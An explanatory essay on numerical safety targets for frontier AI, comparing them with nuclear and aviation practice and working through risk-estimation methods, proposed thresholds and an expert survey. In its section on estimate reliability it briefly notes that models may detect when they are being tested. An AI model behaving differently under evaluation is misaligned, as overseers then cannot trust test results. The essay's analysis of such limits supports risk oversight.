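# Are numerical AI safety targets useful when compliance cannot be demonstrated?

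## Safety targets stated as probabilities, and what it takes to show they are met

A numerical safety target is a stated maximum probability or frequency of a specified harm. Regulators and engineers have set such targets for nuclear reactors, aircraft, bridges, dams and car brakes. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects dozens of them. For instance, American design standards aim to keep the annual probability of the mildest class of structural failure in an ordinary building to about 3 in 100,000.

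Some researchers now propose similar numbers for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For example, a rule might require a developer to keep the probability of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 per year. At present, no developer can show that it meets such a target, and no regulator can show that a developer misses it. People disagree about whether the target is worth setting anyway. Reactor regulators, aircraft makers, NASA, banks and courts have all faced versions of this problem, some for decades.

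The target needs several additions before anyone could check it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists what a rule-maker has to settle when setting a risk threshold, meaning a level of estimated risk that a company or regulator judges too high: which harms count, over what period, in what territory, and how directly the AI has to cause them. For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, the paper would usually count only the increase that AI brings. The rule-maker also has to choose a unit, as aviation does with the flight-hour and the nuclear industry with the reactor-year. If the 1 in 10,000 applies to each AI system and ten systems run side by side, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of them is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Suppose that the target covers one system operating for one year (a system-year), and that a catastrophe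 is an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

### Limits, goals and screening values

How much evidence a developer would need depends on what happens if the number is exceeded. A limit is binding, and breaching it has legal consequences. A goal is a level to aim for. A screening value is a frequency below which analysts may leave an event out of the safety analysis.

British nuclear regulation uses legal limits, objectives and screening thresholds. For employees who work with radiation, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists a legal dose limit of 20 millisieverts a year and an objective of 1 millisievert. An employer whose worker receives 5 millisieverts has missed the objective but is within the limit. ONR also lets operators leave accidental aircraft crashes out of their fault analysis if the frequency is demonstrably below once in ten million years. The US Nuclear Regulatory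 Commission (NRC) uses about the same threshold, requiring designers to consider more frequent aircraft accidents if they could release radiation beyond the commission's guidelines.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, treats a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These figures look like limits but have no legal force. Inspectors use them to decide where to look, and the draft warns against treating the lower one as a target. Under ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), an operator above the upper figure may continue only if it can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and it must have a plan to reduce the risk. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable,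 whatever the number.

A breach of a limit may end in court, so showing that a limit is met requires evidence that would hold up there. A goal can guide decisions even when estimates are rough. For a screening value, the analyst only needs to be confident whether an event's frequency is above or below the threshold, although that can be difficult when the threshold is once in ten million years.

### Ways of showing that a system meets its target

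Demonstrating compliance means giving evidence strong enough for an outsider to accept that the system meets the target. The simplest evidence is a record of operation without accidents. Statisticians can estimate how strong this evidence is with a short calculation called the rule of three.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

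(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula (for n above 30) to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations has grounds to rule out a death rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

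Turned round, the formula gives the failure-free experience that a target requires.

| Target | Failure-free experience needed | Calendar time with 100 units running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per system-year | 3,000 system-years | 30 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per system-year | 30,000 system-years | 300 years |
| 1 in a million per reactor-year | 3 million reactor-years | 30,000 years |

A hundred system-years without a catastrophe would put the upper bound at 3% a year, which is 300 times the AI target. The figures in the table are minimums. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 a year has a 95% chance of failing the test by having at least one catastrophe in 30,000 system-years. A system would need a true rate of about 1 in 43,000 a year to have an even chance of completing the test without a catastrophe. One catastrophe during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000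 system-years.

Testing can supply trials faster than ordinary use. For example, an engineer can open and close a valve ten thousand times in a month. But the results apply only to the extent that the test resembles real conditions. Testers cannot stage catastrophes to see how often they happen, so they count lesser failures and extrapolate from those. They can also test safeguards one at a time and multiply the results, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule of three, cautions that the pessimism in each bound compounds when analysts combine several, so the product is no longer a 95% bound.

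Because accidents are rare, analysts estimate their frequency with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models the chains of failures that lead to them. Single failures in a chain are often common enough to count. The NRC set out the method in a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995). Analysts first estimate how often initiating events occur. They then estimate the reliability of the systems that should contain each event, including the chance that several fail together from a common cause.

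An event tree is the usual way to lay this out. An invented reactor, for example, loses its outside power supply once in ten years. A generator should then start, but it fails to 1 time in 100. If it fails, a separate cooling system should take over, and that also fails 1 time in 100.

| Generator | Separate cooling | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
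| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 |
| Fails | Fails | Fuel damage | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 |

The 1 in 100 figure for the generator may itself come from a fault tree, in which analysts work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, such as an empty fuel tank or a dead starter battery. Nuclear analysts combine the two kinds of tree (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

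The tree gives an estimate of fuel damage without waiting for an accident: 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the target of 1 in 10,000. But the multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose that one power loss in 1,000 comes from a flood that also disables the generator and the cooling system. Such floods add 1 in 10,000 a year, which raises the total elevenfold and makes the reactor miss its target.

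A surrogate measure is a quantity that is easier to assess than the one that matters and is used in its place. American reactor regulators use core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel, as a surrogate for deaths among people nearby. AI developers use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model has a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, but don't state a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues object that capabilities alone often leave out context, such as how many attackers there are and what they want. Meeting the surrogate is evidence of meeting the target only to the extent that someone has established the link between the two.

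Expert judgement fills whatever gaps remain, and for frontier AI the gaps are wide. Koessler and colleagues note that past incidents provide little data, so estimates have to draw mostly on modelling and judgement, which are less reliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, a paper on risk assessment in public debate, defends using such estimates, arguing that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that nobody has anything better when a decision has to be made. That is a good reason to use rough estimates to decide, but a much weaker reason for an outsider to accept them as proof of compliance.

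Operators combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is safe. ONR wants its arguments to be independent and diverse, so that the conclusion does not depend on any single one.

### Why compliance may be impossible to demonstrate

The most familiar obstacle is that failures are rare, and the rule of three shows how much failure-free testing a target requires. Rarity alone need not prevent analysts from showing that a target is met. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can estimate probabilities far lower than accident records alone could establish, as long as analysts can measure the failure rates of the parts and know how the parts fit together.

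That condition fails when analysts leave failure paths out of the model, as with the flood above. According to *Dark Speculation (2025)*, a paper on AI risk analysis, the central limitation in frontier AI is that analysts cannot list all the possible catastrophes, let alone assign them probabilities, because many of the risks are unanticipated.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what hidden flaws do to a low estimate. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe X has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument A is sound. The full probability is

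P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

"Probing the Improbable" gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall estimate about a thousand times the reported one. The paper treats 1 in 1,000 as a generously low chance of a flaw, because one statistical study implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. The flaw may be in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic, and even a simple mistake can matter: a Mars probe was lost in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

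Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flaw in it is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because practically any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* gives an extreme example, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure is far smaller than the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning.

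How much this correction matters for a target of 1 in 10,000 depends on the inputs. The example's inputs would add only 1% to the estimate, but less favourable ones seem more realistic for AI. If a risk model has a 1 in 10 chance of missing something important, and the yearly chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 100, the total yearly risk is at least 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the target, however low the model's own estimate is. A second argument, independent of the first, would bring the total closer to the target.

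Some systems also change faster than evidence about them accumulates. The rule of three holds only if p stays the same throughout, so the count restarts with each new version of an AI system unless someone can show that the old record carries over. ONR expects the periodic safety review of a nuclear plant to look at least ten years ahead, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months and users keep connecting them to new tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave such margins out, and setting one requires guessing how far the system will improve.

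Adversaries adapt, which means their attempts can't be treated as independent trials. An attacker who has failed a thousand times may try something else, so past failures predict the next attempt less reliably than a pump's past starts predict its next one. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security decisions because a planned attack by an "intelligent adversary" does not lend itself to numerical estimation in the way that many accidents do. Its inspectors judge security qualitatively, from government threat assessments, the attractiveness of targets and the possible consequences. Researchers have still produced numbers for AI misuse. Ziosi and colleagues describe work on nine models of cyber risk, in which analysts split an attack into steps, estimate a baseline without AI, and then use test results to estimate how AI changes it. These estimates depend on how analysts currently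 expect attackers to behave.

Most of these difficulties come from lack of knowledge rather than chance variation. Chance variation remains even when the odds are known, which is why nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die. Lack of knowledge is doubt about the odds themselves, as with a die that may be loaded. More throws would show whether the die is loaded but would never make the next throw predictable. In the event tree, chance determines whether the generator starts on a given day, but lack of knowledge leaves analysts unsure whether its failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. In its Federal Register statement, the NRC says that PRA often exposes such gaps rather than creating them. It describes the modelling of harmful actions by staff and of management's influence as poorly developed.

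Suppose the target is a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000. Analysts are 90% confident that an AI system's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The most likely value is ten times better than the target requires. The average weighted by confidence is about 1 in 9,200, which narrowly misses the target. A regulator who insisted on 95% confidence would have to use 1 in 1,000. Unless the rule-maker specifies which of these figures counts, the developer and the regulator can disagree about compliance while using the same analysis.

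### Three claimed benefits and two charges

Supporters argue that a numerical target makes tradeoffs explicit, because a developer has to state in advance how much risk it will accept and for what benefit. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have strong incentives to find any estimate acceptable in hindsight, and that common units let them compare spending on different dangers. The case for targets would be stronger if developers had delayed decisions, reversed them or spent money because a risk estimate was too high, and weaker if they routinely changed the target when it became inconvenient.

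Another claimed benefit is that numerical targets guide regulators. An agency with a number can decide where to demand further risk reduction and where to stop, and can leave the choice of safeguards to the company. However, it needs the expertise to check the company's estimates. Rules and inspection priorities that trace back to the target would be evidence of this benefit. If regulators relied on other rules and cited the number afterwards, the benefit was small.

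Numerical targets could also be useful in liability cases, where a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could compare the developer's conduct with a published figure. The argument for this use would be stronger if judgments relied on such figures, and weaker if courts disregarded them or if companies avoided responsibility by citing estimates that nobody could check.

Critics object to false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare unlike risks or allocate money. This objection is stronger where officials treated the first figure as firm and later estimates, or accidents, differed from it by a factor of ten or more, and weaker where decision-makers used the whole range and later evidence fell within it.

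The other charge against numerical targets is that companies will game them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. A company that may proceed only if its estimate is low has a reason to produce a low estimate, and an uncertain method gives it room to do so. Even Zamalloa-Chion, who wants strict standards for AI, fears regulation that requires "fake low probabilities". ONR evidently expects similar behavior from nuclear operators. In its draft, it lets them omit faults rarer than about 1 in 100,000 a year from one type of analysis, but tells them not to subdivide similar faults to evade the requirements. Otherwise, an operator could split a fault with a frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year into four variants, each below the threshold. Estimates that cluster just under a threshold, or that fall when a rule is introduced although the plant has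 not changed, would be signs of gaming. If outsiders recalculated the estimates and confirmed them, that would be evidence against it.

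## Proposed probability limits for catastrophic harm from AI

Published probability limits for AI range from a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure to a 1 in a billion yearly chance of human extinction. The range is wide partly because the harms differ so much in severity. Few limits are available to compare, because most researchers in this area have proposed ways to choose a limit and left the choice to regulators.

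### Who has proposed which numbers

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote the first full treatment of the idea in 2024. They offer a template for a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points, but they don't specify either figure.

Some regulators in other industries have based their limits on the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. A few compared costs with benefits, and most seem to have copied figures from another industry or country. Copying works fairly well for the risk to one person, where many regulators have settled on 1 in a million a year. It gives little guidance about large accidents, for which the figures differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident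 killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. British authorities treat 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss threshold for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for an AI catastrophe with 1,000 deaths would therefore match the British figure and be 100,000 times as lenient as the Swiss one.

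Benefits are also hard to weigh. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation a ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits, but revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. A rule that limits the increase in risk also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers already use inconsistent baselines, including human performance.

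In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, describe how a company could use a numerical risk limit to guide everyday decisions. They start from a risk tolerance, their name for a risk threshold. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, though they think regulators should set the actual limit. They also want developers to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, and a limit of 10% a year would need substantial justification.

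The company then models how the harm would occur and translates the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, each consisting of a level of capability and the quality of safeguards it requires. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model with a certain score on hacking tests would carry a yearly risk of 1 in 100 without safeguards. Its safeguards may then fail against at most 1 in 100 of the attempts that would otherwise end in catastrophe. A more capable model with an unprotected risk of 1 in 20 would need safeguards that fail at most 1 time in 500.

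A failure target for safeguards is much easier to test than the risk tolerance it is derived from. By the rule of three, 300 realistic test attacks without a success would support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. Nobody can test the risk without safeguards in the same way, so meeting the failure target keeps the risk within the tolerance only if the risk model is right.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) calculates a safeguard target for cyberattacks. It multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracts the result without AI from the result with AI. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. The paper compares this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's and New York's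 definitions of catastrophic risk. To stay below that figure, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates (1 ÷ 67.9).

The 1.5% figure is less exact than it looks. The calculation starts from an estimate of $500 billion of cybercrime a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted exposure would be about 7% at the low end of that interval and 0.7% at the high end. Most other inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own assumptions, and they describe the result as illustrative. They instead base their proposed trigger for extra safeguards on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network at all within a fixed computing budget. No model did so before 2026, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to support any number.

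Expected harm also differs from the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster or from frequent, smaller losses to fraud. In this calculation, almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. A company could cut the total sharply by reducing these crimes without changing the chance of a disaster.

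In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, chose not to set limits themselves. They advise rule-makers to match the likelihood of each outcome to its severity and to add a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, although they accept that an estimate may produce only a very broad plausible range. Several of them later proposed calculating the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold, which could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. That proposal, explained by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it.

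The strictest figures come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he put it closer to 1 in 100 million a year. The chief executives of Google and Anthropic have estimated the probability of catastrophe from AI at 10% and 25%, respectively. These are guesses with no stated time period, but even a 10% chance spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's more lenient limit.

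Russell starts from a limit for nuclear meltdowns that is stricter than the official ones. Zamalloa-Chion's table lists national targets for core damage of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year, and only the Russian and French targets for a large release of radiation are as low as 1 in ten million. Russell's limit for extinction, however, is lenient relative to the meltdown limit. Extinction would kill about a million times as many people as a meltdown with 8,000 deaths, but its limit is only 10 to 100 times lower.

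### How far a company should rely on the number

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly by comparing them with capability thresholds. If nobody has estimated the risk from each ability, a company may set a capability threshold for a harmless one, or accept much more risk from one ability than from another. A risk threshold refers to the harm itself. It also gives a company a reason to act on risk estimates it might otherwise ignore. It should last longer than a list of required safeguards, because companies can meet it by any means that work. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would be enough to divide a safety budget sensibly between dangers.

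SaferAI argues that companies cannot avoid choosing a number. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about an earlier version of its framework, describes a conversation that its staff often encountered. One person objects that a model is too dangerous under the planned safeguards because a scenario with more than a million deaths is quite likely. The other puts the chance at 5% and finds that acceptable, since not building the model seems at least as risky. Their disagreement about safeguards turns out to be about how likely the disaster is and how much risk to accept. A capability threshold without a stated risk resolves neither question and makes both disagreements harder to see. This is a good argument for writing the number down, even if the 5% is a poor estimate.

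Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is estimating the risk. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. Koessler and colleagues also respond to the common objection that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that no supplier could foresee them all or should answer for them. They reply that courts already deal with this problem, because causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable. A rule-maker can likewise specify which effects count.

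Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that no one assessor controls the total and low estimates are harder to engineer. For a biological attack, for example, one person would estimate how much AI helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. Regulators may still have to make their own estimates. Setting a threshold also requires judgements about the value of lives and of future generations. They point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

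They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk estimate above the risk threshold could also require a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. As estimates improve, companies could give risk thresholds more weight.

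Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too risky if it has good reasons to consider the risk estimate unreliable. This weakens the argument that a limit fixed in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that any result is acceptable, because at present a company could nearly always find such reasons. A duty to notify a regulator avoids much of this problem, because it applies whether or not the company believes the estimate.

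### Objections from industry and other experts

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, participants warned against comparing AI with those two industries, because frontier AI keeps changing and has so many uses. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Others worried that expressing a threshold as a probability makes it look like a technical finding, although it includes a judgement about how safe is safe enough.

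*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* accepts that the first risk estimates for nuclear reactors were poor, but argues that producing them made experts publish their methods and invite criticism, which led to a much better understanding of how reactors fail. AI estimates could improve in the same way. But reactor analysts could identify most of the failures in advance, and Jackson and colleagues say that this is not possible for frontier AI.

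The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, agrees in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm in society. It considers them too hard to implement for now because AI lacks the accident data and well-understood failures that aviation regulators could draw on. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, and most company frameworks use them. The forum's members would have to comply with any binding limit, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but GovAI's researchers reached nearly the same one.

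Zamalloa-Chion raises a different danger, that AI companies might meet a regulator's limit with "fake low probabilities". The post gives the example of companies producing clever arguments that the probability of doom is 1 in 10 billion. A strict limit makes this more likely, because no honest estimate could support such a figure. Zamalloa-Chion would rather have abundant caution than perfectly calibrated estimates, with companies reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

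### What experts said in a survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, asked experts about many of these points in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, including 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

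| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable estimation methods is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Goodhart's law is a challenge | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
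| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

Of all 98 statements, the experts gave the one about outside verification the highest rating. Yet they also agreed that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking, so outsiders cannot yet check the risk thresholds they supported. Their answers fit the view that risk thresholds should inform decisions. They were lukewarm about whether thresholds should be numerical, with 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Private-sector experts were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), whereas the others mildly favoured it (0.70).

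The survey is weak evidence that thresholds are worth having, since it included no question about whether they are appropriate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are. Schuett also co-wrote the GovAI paper that reached a conclusion similar to the survey answers. One of the 45 participants in a public consultation that ran alongside the survey objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

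### How analysts estimate the risk

Most numerical estimates of AI misuse follow a chain of events, much like the event tree for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues describe SaferAI's six-step method. Analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. They break each scenario down into the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every stage, and the harm that follows. They use historical data to estimate these quantities for a world without AI. Next they pick benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and ask experts how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to produce a range for the yearly harm.

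Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a language model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. They propose a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

Multiplying works only for stages that an attacker has to pass one after another. Often there are alternatives. An attacker might enter a network by tricking an employee, with probability p, or through a software flaw, with probability q. Anterola and colleagues give the probability that at least one works as

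1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the attacker gets in 19% of the time. An analyst who models only one route would underestimate the risk by about half.

Few experts understand both AI and threats such as ransomware, so SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts. Anterola and colleagues report that a human panel checked the effect of AI in only one of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios. Jackson and colleagues consider the use of language models circular, because the models giving the estimates are of the same kind as the models being assessed. More capable models might even distort the answers.

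Someone also has to think of the scenarios. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while another independently estimates their likelihoods and damages, as an insurer would. This may reveal dangers that analysts would otherwise miss, but it can't show that none have been left out.

### A worked example

A hypothetical chain of factors shows how uncertainty builds up. For each factor, experts give a median and a range. They think the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and they are 90% sure it lies within the range. Every range runs from one third of the median to three times the median.

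| Factor | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 0.67 to 6 |
| Share that get past the AI system's safeguards | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
| Share of those that carry out the attack | 1% | 0.33% to 3% |
| Share of completed attacks that kill at least 1,000 people | 3% | 1% to 9% |

Multiplying the medians gives 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 3 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying the four lowest values together, and then the four highest, would give a range that extends a factor of 81 in either direction. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all four would rarely fall on the same side.

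Suppose that each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, 90% of the values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A factor of 3 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of ln 3 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.67. When independent factors multiply, the squares of their standard deviations add up, so the product has a standard deviation of

σ = 0.67 × √4 ≈ 1.34

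The 90% range of the product extends 1.645 × 1.34 ≈ 2.2 either way on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 9. The yearly risk therefore runs from about 3 in a million to 2.7 in 10,000. The mean is higher than the median, because the high values pull it up:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.00003 × 2.44 ≈ 7 in 100,000

The mean meets a target of 1 in 10,000. But the target is 0.9 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, which leaves about an 18% chance that the true risk exceeds it. US reactor policy compares the mean with the target, so a regulator who followed that approach would accept this system. One who wanted 95% confidence that the true risk is below the target would reject it and require a median of about 1 in 90,000 or lower.

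Whether the estimate meets the target also depends on whether the errors in its factors are independent. Experts who underestimate how much a model helps with one step probably underestimate it for the others too. If the errors in each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 90% range widens to a factor of about 32 either way. The mean rises to 2.8 in 10,000, nearly three times the target, even though the median and range for each factor are unchanged.

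### How reliable the estimates are

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop they held with 22 experts. They report that most current risk models assume that risk factors are independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Estimating the correlations quickly becomes impractical, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45. A more detailed risk model can give a false sense of accuracy because each added step needs data that nobody has.

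Many estimates may also be too low, because they cover only the scenarios that analysts chose to model. Such an estimate can show that a system misses a numerical target, if the risk from the modelled scenarios alone exceeds it, but not that the system meets it. Jackson and colleagues therefore say that setting thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while a lower bound may be enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first.

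The inputs also have problems. Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, but not how often people would use it to do harm. Models may detect that they are being tested, and a test can quickly become too easy for them. SaferAI used the hacking benchmark Cybench in its 2025 cyber estimates, but Anterola and colleagues had excluded it by July 2026 because models already scored about 93%. Incident records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use it, analysts will also lose the baseline of attacks without AI that the method needs.

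The hardest problem is checking the final number. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there has been no AI catastrophe to check a model of AI risk against, and the estimate is meant to help prevent one. Workshop participants hoped that combining several weak sources of evidence would give estimates accurate to at least the nearest power of ten. That would be enough to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from a target of 1 in 10,000, but not to show whether the target is met in a case like the one above, where the median is about a third of the target.

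Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions instead of looking for the best one. Two models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. A company could use the estimates now for such comparisons. Researchers can also test some steps in a chain by experiment. In an uplift study, for example, they give novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a hacking task. The results can correct the estimated probability of success at that step, but they don't show how many people will attempt an attack.

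## The 1986 safety goals for US nuclear reactors

In August 1986, the NRC set goals for the most risk a nuclear power plant should add to the lives of people nearby. For deaths soon after an accident, the goal works out to about 5 in 10 million a year. The commissioners published the numbers as levels to aim for, although they acknowledged in the same policy statement that the methods for estimating such risks were very uncertain and that the data had gaps.

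### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators originally approved reactors without estimating the probability of an accident. They chose certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required designs that could withstand them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of the goals, notes that this approach did not directly address the question of how safe is safe enough.

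The Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk. The government began it in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to extend a law that limits the industry's liability for accidents. Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to model the two main types of American reactor. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) gives the study's best estimate of the probability of a core melt as 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

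When the NRC published the study in October 1975, it said in a press release that a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Joseph Hendrie, a later NRC chairman, quoted these claims in a statement to Congress because the commission was retracting its endorsement of the study's summary (Hendrie, 1979).

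The retraction followed a review the NRC had ordered in 1977 after a congressman complained about the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group of seven reviewers, which included past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain its error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much.

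Some features of the study biased its estimate upward. The team used regulators' cautious assumptions and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other features, such as a weak treatment of failures with a common cause, biased the estimate downward. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They pointed out that no set of event trees can be complete, so analysts can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they have left out adds little to the risk.

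In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis was asked whether this meant the study's findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were. He replied, "That's exactly right."

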